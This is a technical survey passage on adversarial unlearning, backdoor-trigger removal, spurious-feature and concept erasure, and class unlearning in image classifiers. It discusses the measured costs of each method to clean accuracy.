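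The MNIST experiments and the labelling by Bartoldson's team provide the missing human judgements, and both support the same conclusion. Meaningful and non-robust features overlap almost by definition once the budget is large enough to turn one class into another, because the features that distinguish the two classes are then non-robust. How much they overlap at commonly used budgets is an empirical question. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack changed or destroyed the visible class in about 7% of test images. This is a lower bound on the overlap, since a perturbation can weaken a meaningful feature, such as a cat's whiskers, and still leave enough of the animal for a person to name it.

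## Repeatedly finding and unlearning class-wide perturbations

Adversarial training gives the experimenter little control over which features a network stops using. A narrower procedure searches a trained network for one universal perturbation that pushes many images towards the same class, trains the network to ignore it, and then searches again. Security researchers developed this procedure to repair networks that someone had tampered with. On an untampered network, it removes patterns learned from clean data, and some of these may be real features of the class.

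### The loop step by step

The procedure needs a trained network and a set of correctly labelled clean images, often only a few thousand.

1. Choose a target class t and a perturbation budget ε.
2. Search for a single perturbation δ within the budget that makes the network assign as many images as possible from other classes to t.
3. Add δ to some of the images, keep their correct labels, and fine-tune the network on these together with clean images. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network, usually briefly and in small steps.
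4. Measure clean accuracy on new images, both overall and for class t alone, and check whether δ still works.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated network. Stop when no perturbation within the budget moves many images, or when clean accuracy falls below a limit set in advance.

The search in step 2 can use gradient descent on the average loss over many images, as Park and colleagues did. *Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) describes a method that builds δ one image at a time. For each image, the method computes the smallest further change that would move the perturbed image to the boundary of class t, and adds that change to δ. It stops once δ moves more than a chosen share of the images into t.

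### Planted patterns and real features

An attacker can give a network a backdoor, so that it classifies ordinary images normally but returns a class of the attacker's choice whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary images don't contain the trigger, so in principle the network can stop responding to it without losing clean accuracy.

A pattern that real members of the class share is different. Suppose a beak of a certain shape is visible in 60% of photographs of juncos, a kind of small bird, and in 2% of photographs of other birds. Seeing it should multiply the odds of "junco" by 60/2 = 30. Now fine-tune the network on images in which half of the other birds carry an added copy of this beak. The beak is then present in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 51% of them, so in the fine-tuning data seeing it multiplies the odds by only 60/51, or about 1.2. A network that fits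 these data will almost ignore the beak, although it is as informative as before in unmodified photographs. The network will ignore real beaks less if it learns to tell them from the added copies, for example because the copies are fainter or always in the same corner.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, found such a pattern in an untampered ImageNet network. A 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made the network classify 78% of hummingbird images as juncos. In CIFAR-10 networks, a pattern that pushed images towards "deer" looked like antlers. *Universal Soldier* (2023) describes both kinds of pattern in one network, trained on handwritten digits with a trigger for a single class. The search recovered the trigger for that class and shapes characteristic of the digits themselves for the others. According to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning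 Models* (2022), class-wide patterns are widespread in untampered networks and as dangerous as planted ones. Pruning suspicious units did little to remove them, while adversarial fine-tuning looked more promising.

Liu and colleagues also compared how hard the two kinds of pattern are to unlearn. They ran the loop on five untampered and five tampered CIFAR-10 networks with the same repair budget, and measured success by the size of the smallest patch that still worked afterwards.

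| Networks | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Patch size before | Patch size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 88.7% | 85.9% | 25.8 | 60.2 |
| Tampered | 86.4% | 85.4% | 19 | 97 |

Unlearning natural patterns lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points, while unlearning planted ones lowered it by 1.0, and the smallest working patch grew more than twice as much in the tampered networks. These results are consistent with natural patterns carrying real evidence. But the comparison covers only ten networks and has no group fine-tuned on clean images alone, so fine-tuning itself may have caused part of both losses. Liu and colleagues present it as an initial result.

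Their main contribution is a test that an experimenter could use to detect when the loop has begun to remove class features. For two classes, such as hummingbird and junco, the test looks for the smallest set of units whose activations can be swapped between the classes so that the network classifies each as the other. It then finds the corresponding set for hummingbirds with and without the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch consists of the features that separate the classes, and unlearning it would probably make the network worse at telling them apart. On networks from a public competition, the test eliminated 78% to 100% of the false alarms raised by a backdoor scanner, but the share of real backdoors missed rose by up to 30%. In one case, the test misidentified a planted red polygon as a natural feature because the network used red borders to tell the two classes apart.

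### Shared adversarial training

The most detailed measurements on untampered networks come from a method that finds new perturbations for every training batch instead of waiting for the network to unlearn one. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) starts from the observation that one perturbation shared by all images can never do more damage than a separate worst-case perturbation for each image. Ordinary adversarial training therefore also protects against universal perturbations, but it is stricter than this protection requires and may reduce clean accuracy unnecessarily.

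Finding a good universal perturbation takes thousands of images, so doing it for every batch would be too slow. Mummadi and colleagues instead divide the batch into groups of s images and run PGD on each group's average loss to find one perturbation for the whole group. With s = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training, and as s grows the perturbations become closer to universal. They also cap the loss on each image, since otherwise the attack could raise the average by making the network extremely wrong about a few images while leaving the rest correctly classified.

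They fine-tuned a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with groups of 64, and a wide ResNet on 200 ImageNet classes with groups of 32. In the table, "threshold" is the size of the smallest universal perturbation they could find that made the network misclassify 75% of images. Training budgets and thresholds are ℓ∞ distances on the 0–255 scale.

| Training budget | CIFAR-10, separate perturbations: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, shared: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, shared: threshold | ImageNet, shared: clean accuracy | ImageNet, shared: threshold |
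|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.25% | 93.25% | 14.9 | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| 2 | 91.55% | 93.34% | 20.7 | 77.41% | 14.9 |
| 6 | 86.58% | 92.27% | 27.9 | 75.22% | 19.7 |
| 10 | 81.97% | 91.30% | 36.1 | 72.74% | 25.6 |
| 14 | 78.75% | 89.94% | 44.1 | 70.04% | 28.9 |
| 18 | 73.29% | 88.25% | 43.6 | 66.97% | 30.1 |
| 26 | 63.63% | 83.94% | 50.8 | 56.99% | 33.4 |

At a budget of 2, the threshold rose by 39% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet, while clean accuracy barely changed on either dataset. Later gains came with much larger losses in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, increasing the budget from 18 to 26 raised the threshold by only three steps and lowered clean accuracy by ten points. The removal example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones follows the same pattern.

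The perturbations also changed in appearance. Against the original CIFAR-10 network, the universal perturbation looked like fine-grained noise and was almost invisible when added to a photograph. As the budget used to harden the network grew, the perturbation became plainly visible, then structured, and finally object-like. The object-like perturbation completely hid the cat in the test photograph, and Mummadi and colleagues judged that a person could not have classified the result either. On ImageNet, the perturbations became smoother as the budget grew. In a street-scene task, where the network labels every pixel, the perturbation designed to make it predict a chosen wrong scene showed patterns of that scene.

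This progression suggests that the network first stops responding to faint patterns, so an attacker then needs a perturbation that looks more like a real member of another class. But the researchers judged the perturbations' appearance by eye, and a perturbation that looks like an object doesn't prove that training removed features of that object. The network may instead now respond mainly to those features.

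Mummadi and colleagues explain why the training acts on positive evidence in particular. A perturbation made for one image can erase details of the object as well as add details of another class. A universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker hasn't seen, so it can't erase their individual details and mostly adds structure. Training against it teaches the network to give less weight to added structure. In the street-scene task, networks trained this way withstood targeted universal perturbations of up to about 112 steps, compared with 63 for ordinary adversarial training, but they were less resistant to perturbations made for a single image.

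The same study tried two earlier versions of the loop on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. One computed ten universal perturbations, fine-tuned on them for five passes through the data, and repeated this for five rounds. The other added a new perturbation to a growing collection at each pass. At the same clean accuracy, both protected less well than ordinary adversarial training. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted to a fixed set of perturbations, learning to ignore those patterns but not similar ones.

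These experiments are the closest match to the full loop on an ordinary classifier, but their main results compare separate networks trained with different budgets instead of following one network from round to round. They also do not report accuracy for individual classes. A limited literature search found no study that continues the loop on an untampered classifier until the perturbations resemble class objects and records overall and per-class accuracy after every round. It is therefore unknown whether clean accuracy falls gradually or drops suddenly once the perturbations become recognisable.

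### Class-wide changes of colour and tone

The budget also limits which patterns the loop can find. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) searched for changes that spread over the whole image and adapt to its content, such as a shift in colour tone. One such change made an ordinary ImageNet network classify 96% of fish photographs as a bird. People would still see a fish, but the altered colours resembled those in photographs of the bird. Colour tone helps to predict the class in the data, much as a background does, although it doesn't define the animal.

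Tao and colleagues then hardened five ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They measured the class distance, which is how large a change of this kind must be to turn images of one class into another. Their method raised the average distance by 64% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points, from 92.5% to 91.1%. Adversarial training with universal ℓ∞ perturbations lowered accuracy by 1.5 points but raised the distance by less than 2%. Tao and colleagues add that a larger budget for the universal perturbations would reduce accuracy much more.

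Their own method scored well partly because they used the same kind of perturbation for training and for measuring distance. The hardened networks also averaged less than 2% accuracy under PGD, so removing class-wide patterns had left most of the fragile patterns that an attacker can exploit in individual images.

### Minimax unlearning

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write the whole loop as one optimisation problem,

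min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where C is the budget and the sum runs over n clean images. In ordinary adversarial training the maximum is inside the average, so every image has its own δ. Here it is outside, and all the images share one.

The obvious way to solve this is to alternate between finding δ and updating θ. In 20 runs of this loop on a tampered CIFAR-10 network, the share of images on which the trigger still worked differed widely between runs, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically. Part of the problem is the search for δ, because some of the changes made for separate images can cancel out when they are added together.

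The update is also slightly wrong. When θ changes, the worst perturbation δ(θ) changes with it, so the gradient of the loss H(δ(θ), θ) has two parts,

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The naive loop uses only ∂H/∂θ. This is correct if δ is an exact maximum inside the budget, because ∂H/∂δ is then zero. An approximate search leaves ∂H/∂δ nonzero, and ignoring its contribution to the gradient can send the update in the wrong direction. Zeng and colleagues estimate that contribution using second derivatives of the loss. With this correction, a single update was often enough to disable a trigger.

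They tested the method on networks with seven different triggers, each aimed at one class, using 5,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from about 85% to between 82.3% and 84.1%, a loss of 1.3 to 2.5 points. The triggers worked on at least 98% of images before unlearning and on 3% to 18% afterwards. When one network contained all seven triggers, aimed at seven classes, clean accuracy fell from 86.0% to 77.4%.

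Zeng and colleagues reported the CIFAR-10 results at the point where clean accuracy had dropped to about the level of the most effective competing method, so the size of these losses depends partly on that comparison and isn't a fixed effect of unlearning. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, they ran 100 rounds, and clean accuracy rose in every case, for example from 97.7% to 99.4%. The fine-tuning images were new to the network and probably raised its accuracy more than unlearning lowered it. Clean accuracy can therefore rise even when the network loses features, and it can also fall for other reasons.

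### Protecting clean features

Networks often lose old abilities when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat unlearning as a deliberate use of this effect. The network should forget the trigger and nothing else. In a linear approximation, moving the weights from θ₀ to θ changes the output for a clean image x by

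∇f(x) · (θ − θ₀)

The output for an image x stays the same if the weight change is perpendicular to the gradient ∇f(x). Ideally, unlearning would move the weights in the opposite direction from learning the trigger, and perpendicular to the gradients for clean images. These goals conflict if learning the trigger and learning the class moved the weights in similar directions.

To approximate this ideal, Zhu and colleagues search for perturbations that activate the backdoor but leave the image's own content recognisable to the network. During fine-tuning, they add the penalty

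(θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀)

where F estimates how strongly each weight affects the predictions on clean images. Weights that matter little to those predictions can move freely, while changes to important ones are expensive.

Clean accuracy still fell by an average of 4.3 points, from 89.9% to 85.6%, across eight kinds of trigger in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, while the triggers' average success rate fell from 99.6% to 1.4%. The loss was 4 points or less for six triggers but 8.9 and 10.5 points for the other two, which the networks had learned in close connection with real features of the target class. Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger losses to this entanglement. A second set of runs in the same paper weakens that explanation, because the loss was 6.5 points instead of 10.5 for one of those two triggers and 6.3 points instead of 1.9 for a simple patch.

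The second set also included a reference case in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on images that contain it. Even then, clean accuracy fell by 3.0 points on average over ten triggers, compared with 6.1 for the full method. The full method's additional loss of about three points may come from perturbations that only approximate the trigger and carry some class content, or from other differences between the two procedures.

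The low success rates don't prove that a feature is gone, either. After several competing methods, brief fine-tuning with a few triggered images brought the backdoor back on more than half of the images on average, so a network can stop using a feature as evidence while still computing it. After the method of Zhu and colleagues, the backdoor came back on 12% of the images, close to the 10% of the reference case.

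### Unlearning the clean features instead

If a planted trigger is largely separate from the features of ordinary images, the reverse operation should work too. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Expose Before You Defend*, fine-tuned tampered networks to increase their loss on clean images, with a limit so that the loss did not grow out of control. On CIFAR-10, 500 images, or 1% of the training set, were enough to bring clean accuracy down to about chance, while the trigger still led to its target class. They scored the separation as

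(A_trigger − A_clean) / A_trigger

where A_trigger is the trigger's success rate and A_clean is the clean accuracy, both averaged over the unlearning period. A score of 1 means that clean accuracy has vanished while the trigger still works. Across ten kinds of trigger, the average was 0.92.

The score exaggerates the separation because, after unlearning, the networks tended to return the target class for every image, with or without the trigger. A network that always returns the target class has a perfect trigger success rate. Still, the networks collapsed to the planted class rather than another, which suggests that the planted association outlasted the clean features. The experiment supports the idea that a planted trigger can be removed with little loss of clean accuracy, but it provides little evidence about natural patterns, which the network learned from the same images as everything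 else.

### Destroying the target class

A trigger also stops working if the network can no longer recognise the target class at all. In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) warns that a low trigger success rate can hide this outcome, and therefore reports clean accuracy for the target class separately. Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of this damage because it averages over all classes. In a test with ten equally common classes, losing half of the correct answers for one class lowers overall accuracy by at most five points. With 1,000 classes, the drop is at most 0.05 points.

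Yu edited the networks' activations during use instead of fine-tuning the networks. An obvious edit is to delete the direction in which a trigger shifts the last layer's activations. In CIFAR-10 networks, this direction was almost parallel to the one that the final layer uses to recognise the target class, with a cosine similarity between 0.93 and 0.97. Deleting it disabled a simple patch trigger in most images, but three diffuse triggers still worked on 68% to 94% of images. Because the two directions are so close, an edit can easily remove too little to stop the trigger or so much that the network gets worse at recognising the target class.

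Yu's own method flags images with unusual activations and replaces those activations with the average for images outside the target class.

| Edit | Trigger success | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 95.4% | 96.9% |
| Replace flagged images only | 7.1% | 89.2% | 84.7% |
| Replace every image | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |

The last row is the degenerate success that Yu warns about. The selective edit is far better, but the target class still lost 12 points, while the other nine classes lost an average of between 5 and 6 points. With a different target class, overall clean accuracy was 88.5%, but accuracy on that class was 72.6%.

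The unlearning loop carries the same risk. Each round fine-tunes the network on images of other classes that contain signs of class t. One way the network can fit these images is to require more evidence before predicting t. It will then misclassify some real members of t, starting with those that are small, blurred or partly hidden. Accuracy on other classes may rise slightly because the network mistakes fewer of their images for t, which would partly hide the loss on t in the overall accuracy.

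### Three causes of lost accuracy

A fall in clean accuracy after the loop can have three causes. The network may have stopped using a pattern that predicts the class, such as the junco's beak. Suppressing the pattern may have damaged other features that share its units. Or fine-tuning may have made the network forget things unrelated to the pattern, especially when the fine-tuning set is small.

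The simplest control is to fine-tune a copy of the network on the same clean images, for the same number of steps, without any perturbation. Any accuracy this copy loses is due to fine-tuning alone. Several results suggest that this loss can be large. When Zeng and colleagues removed the same trigger with fewer clean images, the loss in clean accuracy rose from 1.3 points with 5,000 images to 4.9 with 500 and 8.0 with 100. Tao and colleagues applied two repair methods designed for tampered networks to untampered ones. Clean accuracy fell by 1.2 and 2.0 points on average, but class distances grew by less than 2%, so the networks lost accuracy without becoming much harder to fool. The methods may have removed patterns that this distance doesn't measure, but fine-tuning is the simpler explanation. Fine-tuning can't explain Yu's losses, however, because the weights never changed.

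A second copy of the classifier should train on images with random perturbations of the same size, because training on perturbed images may lower clean accuracy whatever the perturbation contains. Plain noise is a weak control, though, because it lacks the structure of a universal perturbation. A better control is an upside-down copy of the perturbation, which Elsayed and colleagues used in their experiments with people.

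Per-class accuracy helps show which classes were damaged. Losing the beak feature should mainly hurt juncos and the birds most like them, while forgetting may affect any class that the fine-tuning images represent poorly. Superposition could also hurt unrelated classes. The experimenter should record which wrong answers replace the right ones, since a class can lose accuracy either because the network has become less likely to predict it overall or because the network can no longer distinguish it from a similar class.

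The control that takes the most compute is to train a new network from scratch on data in which the pattern is uncorrelated with the label. For a planted trigger, this only requires leaving out the tampered images. A natural pattern is harder to remove because it is part of the photographs. One option is to add it at random strengths to images of every class throughout training, so that its presence no longer indicates the label. The new network can learn its other features without interference from the deleted one, so its drop in clean accuracy estimates how much unique information the pattern carried. The estimate is too low if other versions of the pattern remain in the images.

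Suppose the original network has 94% clean accuracy and the loop reduces it to 89%. Fine-tuning alone gives 93%, random perturbations give 92.5%, and a new network trained without the pattern reaches 92%. Of the five points lost, about one then comes from fine-tuning, half a point from training on disturbed images, and two from the missing information. The remaining one and a half points would be a rough estimate of the damage to features in shared units. The causes can interact, so the parts may not add up exactly. Each comparison also needs several training runs, because differences of a point or two can arise by chance.

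## Removing spurious features and chosen concepts

The unlearning loop removes whatever pattern its search finds. In other cases, the experimenter can name the feature in advance, such as the water behind a ship, and check directly whether the network still uses it. Removing the feature can lower clean accuracy even when it adds no information about the label beyond the rest of the image.

### Guesses about unseen directions

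Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, explain this with linear regression. Core features z fully determine the answer y, and the spurious feature s is only a weighted sum of the same core features. Take two core features, with

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training example has z = (1, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2. Many weights fit it, and the method picks those with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the weights are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, and their squares sum to 4. With s, the model puts 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, for a sum of only 2. Since s contains αz₂, this model's prediction is really

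2z₁ + αz₂

The model with s estimates a weight of α for a feature that never varied in training, while the model without s estimates 0. The true weight is 2, so the model with s is closer whenever α is between 0 and 4. Removing s makes the squared error sixteen times as large at α = 1.5 but lowers it at α = −1.

The effect can also differ between groups of people or images. With a third core feature, let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The model with s gives z₂ the correct weight of 2 but gives z₃ a weight of −2 instead of 2. Removing s therefore raises the error for a group that varies mainly in z₂ and lowers it for one that varies mainly in z₃.

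A common remedy for spurious features is to balance the data, so that each label occurs equally often with and without the feature. This does not guarantee that the model ignores s. Suppose the core features of the training examples point in perpendicular directions, and ℓᵢ is their length in example i. The weight on s is then

w = Σ (sᵢyᵢ / ℓᵢ²) / (1 + Σ (sᵢ² / ℓᵢ²))

If four examples cover each combination of y = ±1 and s = ±1 once, and ℓ is 1 where s and y agree and 2 where they disagree, then w is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. Examples with faint core features need larger weights on those features to fit, so the model gains more by using s on them. If s and y also depend in the same way on a direction missing from the training data, removing s makes the model's guess about that direction worse. Khani and Liang prove that this can happen even when both the training and test data are balanced.

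### Earrings and lipstick

Khani and Liang tested the idea on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. They trained a small network on 1,000 labelled photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version received an extra input stating whether the person was wearing earrings. The last column of the table shows a version trained with their remedy.

| Group | Share of images | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, self-trained |
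|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Overall accuracy fell by one point, but it rose by 26 points for people wearing only earrings and fell by 11 points for people wearing both. Removal hurt the groups in which earrings predicted the correct label. The average fell because these groups make up two thirds of the images.

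The earrings remained visible in the photographs because Khani and Liang removed only the extra input. The experiment therefore measures the loss of a clean extra signal, which may differ from the loss of a visual pattern that a network has learned. In a similar test with pairs of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.1%, and the gap shrank as the training set grew. This fits the theory, because more examples leave fewer directions undetermined.

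The remedy is robust self-training, which Raghunathan and colleagues used against adversarial perturbations. The model that receives earrings as an input assigns labels to 50,000 more photographs, and a new model learns from these labels without that input. In the regression example, the extra data would let the new model learn the prediction 2z₁ + αz₂ directly from the core features. In theory, the new model reproduces the first model's predictions, including its errors. On CelebA, it recovered most of the lost percentage point of accuracy and kept nearly all of the gain for people wearing only earrings.

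### Suppressing one shortcut among several

Removing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another. Khani and Liang give an example in which two spurious features each have a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the weight on the other to 1. In their CelebA experiment, which used earrings and hair colour as extra inputs, removing hair colour reduced accuracy from 83.9% to 83.5% and accuracy under the worst setting of the earrings input from 68.5% to 66.7%.

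*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) documented this problem and is named after the game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Its UrbanCars benchmark contains pictures of cars in which both the background and a second object predict the label. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) worked out when the effect occurs in a simple model. The classifier adds up independent pieces of evidence, as in the earlier example with one strong feature and many weak ones. A feature that agrees with the label with probability p has strength log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the car itself indicates the right class 92% of the time, the background 90% and the second object 95%. Their strengths are then 2.44, 2.20 and 2.94. The table shows what happens when training suppresses one or both shortcuts. The last three columns cover images in which the car itself indicates the right class.

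| Suppressed | Clean accuracy | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.4% | right | right | wrong |
| Background | 95.0% | right | wrong | wrong |
| Object | 92.0% | right | right | right |
| Both | 92.0% | right | right | right |

With the background suppressed, the classifier gets every image with a misleading object wrong, because the car outweighed the object only in combination with the background. Clean accuracy is still 95%, even though the classifier's answers now depend entirely on the object, which is a shortcut. Suppressing the object instead lowers clean accuracy more but removes this failure in every group.

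The weight on the object never rises in this model. The classifier only loses evidence that used to offset the object, whereas in Khani and Liang's example the weight on the remaining feature grows. Either mechanism could produce the effect that Li and others observed. Alavi proves that suppressing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-off group, though other groups can get worse. In simulations, 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy went in the direction the theory predicts, and deep networks also showed the predicted pattern. The theory assumes that every training image has been edited to break the suppressed shortcut. When only half of the images were edited, 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

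The edits can also damage features the model should still use. For example, a tool that automatically replaces backgrounds may accidentally alter a car while keeping its label. In a simulation with noise-free data, one such image among 1,000 reduced accuracy on the worst-off group to zero once the model had fitted it. A standard penalty on large weights restored some tolerance for these errors.

A test for the suppressed shortcut would not reveal whether the model relies on a different one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that such tests do not establish whether a model now uses meaningful features.

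### Background information in pretrained networks

Robust networks sometimes rely on backgrounds more than ordinary ones do, which makes backgrounds a natural target for removal. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried to remove background information from pretrained networks. They used the Waterbirds dataset, in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They kept the networks' parameters fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of the representation layer.

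The researchers knew the background type of every training image and had a mask showing which pixels belonged to the bird. For each unit in the representation layer, they compared how strongly its activation depended on bird pixels and on background pixels, then kept only the units that responded most to the bird. The table shows results for a ResNet-50, including accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

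| Features given to the linear classifier | Clean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 units | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| The 100 units most responsive to the bird | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Label part of a learned linear split | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| The 20 main directions of that label part | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| All units, classifier trained on balanced backgrounds | 92.3% | 82.9% |

Selecting units helped, but worst-group accuracy was still 15 points below that of a classifier trained on balanced backgrounds. Individual units responded to both bird and background, so deleting a unit removed some information about each, while keeping it retained some background information. In DINOv2, a network trained without labels, no units stood out as background units, and keeping those that responded most to the bird made the classifier worse.

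Darbinyan and colleagues separated the information better by training a linear transformation to split the activations into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. A penalty discouraged statistical dependence between the bird and background parts. They trained the transformation on a rebalanced set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common.

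Clean accuracy rose here because land and water backgrounds are equally common in the test images, so the background no longer helps. Removing background information could lower accuracy on new photographs where the background correlates with the label as it does in the training set.

### Repeated linear erasure

Another way to remove a concept, iterative nullspace projection, deletes directions from a layer's activations one at a time.

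1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, such as the background, from the activations h.
2. Scale its weights to a direction w of length one.
3. Remove that direction from every activation, replacing h with h − (w · h)w.
4. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until it predicts the concept no better than chance.

Removing a concept may take several rounds because a network can represent it along many directions. The early rounds remove the strongest evidence of the concept. If the concept correlates with the class, later rounds increasingly remove information about the class.

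Suppose one coordinate of h is the background, coded as +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A second coordinate represents the bird in the same way, and the bird and background match in 95% of images. The bird coordinate alone identifies the bird in 97.7% of images. A least-squares classifier for the background uses both coordinates because the bird helps to predict the background, so its direction lies 27 degrees from the background axis. Deleting this direction leaves a single number that identifies the bird in only 82% of images. That number still predicts the background in 77% of images, so the next round deletes it too, which removes the rest of the bird signal.

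Rebalancing the data, as Darbinyan and colleagues do, produces a background classifier that does not use the bird coordinate. One round of removal therefore deletes exactly the background coordinate, and the remaining coordinate still identifies 97.7% of birds.

The problem does not depend on the numbers in the example. Suppose the two backgrounds are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of images. A linear classifier that identifies the bird correctly in A% of images then also predicts the background correctly in at least (A − 5)% of images. If erasure limits every linear classifier to 50% accuracy on the background, none can exceed 55% on the bird. Erasing the background down to chance accuracy on correlated data therefore removes almost all the class information that a linear classifier can use.

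Erasure can also remove too little, because later layers are nonlinear and may still be able to use a concept that no linear classifier can predict.

### Dogs after the removal of cats

Forgetting a whole class is an extreme form of concept removal. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, do it with one projection in each layer and no further training. From a small sample of images, they estimate the directions that activations of the unwanted class use, and the directions that the other classes use. With P_f and P_r as the weighted projections onto these two sets, the method suppresses

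P_f (I − P_r)

This is the part specific to the unwanted class, which should leave shared features intact.

Removing cats from a VGG11 network trained on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on only one other class, dogs. When the sample used to protect the other classes contained no dogs, accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 points. Leaving out any other class lowered that class's accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

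On ImageNet, they removed Tibetan terriers and measured accuracy on the five classes the network most often confused with them. In a vision transformer, accuracy on these classes fell from 80.8% to 54.4%, although average accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 78.9%. In a VGG11, accuracy on the similar classes fell from 63.6% to 14.4%, while the average fell by about three points. Either entanglement or superposition could explain these losses.

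When Kodge and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 classes from a network one after another, its average accuracy on the remaining classes tended to increase, because choosing among fewer classes is easier.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, used a more demanding comparison. They deleted half of the couch images from the CIFAR-100 training set, applied several unlearning methods to a ResNet-56, and compared the results with a network retrained from scratch on the remaining images. Retraining shows how much the deletion alone should reduce accuracy, as in the most compute-intensive control for the unlearning loop.

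| Method | All test images | Test images of couches | Retained training images of couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 72.1% | 49.6% | 99.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6% | 31.0% | 66.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5% | 32.0% | 74.6% |
| Local teacher | 70.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |

Gradient ascent adjusts the network to raise its loss on the deleted images. Influence unlearning estimates what the parameters would have been without those images and changes them to match. Its overall accuracy was within a percentage point of retraining, but its accuracy fell by almost 18 points on couches that it should still have recognised.

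Dolgova and Stich derive this pattern for gradient ascent in linear regression. If x_f is the deleted example and x_q another one, the additional squared error on x_q is approximately proportional to

⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

An example with half the overlap is therefore damaged a quarter as much. Methods that give deleted images random labels cause similar damage to images near the deleted ones, because those labels conflict with what a retrained network would predict. To reduce this damage, a small network, called the local teacher, is trained on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones. Using its predictions instead of random labels prevented most of the damage, though accuracy on test images of couches was still 6.6 points below that of a retrained network.

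### Unlearned and retrained features

A network can give the same answers as a retrained one and still use different features. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (November 2026), Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich measure this difference. They train 20 networks for each method, show all of them the same images and extract the directions along which each network's activations vary most. Each direction gives a response pattern with one number per image. They group similar patterns from different networks into a feature, with a strength wₜ based on how much the activations vary along the corresponding directions.

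For every feature of the retrained networks, the researchers find the most similar pattern in the unlearned ones. If ρₜ is the absolute correlation between the two and γ the level that counts as a full match, the penalty and the overall discrepancy are

dₜ = √( 1 − min(1, ρₜ/γ)² )

D = √( Σ (wₜdₜ)² / Σ wₜ² )

Suppose retraining produces two features with strengths 4 and 3. If the unlearned networks match the stronger feature fully and the weaker one at 0.6γ, the penalties are 0 and 0.8, and D is 0.48. D is asymmetric, so swapping the two groups of networks shows which features unlearning has kept or added that retraining would not have learned.

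In the main experiment, they deleted 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to classify flowers.

| Network | Missing features, D | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Original, nothing deleted | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6% |
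| Local teacher | 0.099 | 85.5% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Retraining without the 20 classes did not reduce accuracy on flowers, but most unlearning methods did. On the original test set, representation unlearning came within 0.2 points of retraining, but it lost almost five points on flowers. Influence unlearning did well on flowers because it had changed the network very little, and the network still recognised all the images it was supposed to forget.

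This exception suggests another explanation, that D mostly measures how much an algorithm has disturbed the network. To test this, Dolgova and colleagues added the missing features back to networks unlearned with SalUn, which updates only selected weights. Restoring these features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a second task with pets. Adding random features did not, so the particular missing features seem to matter.

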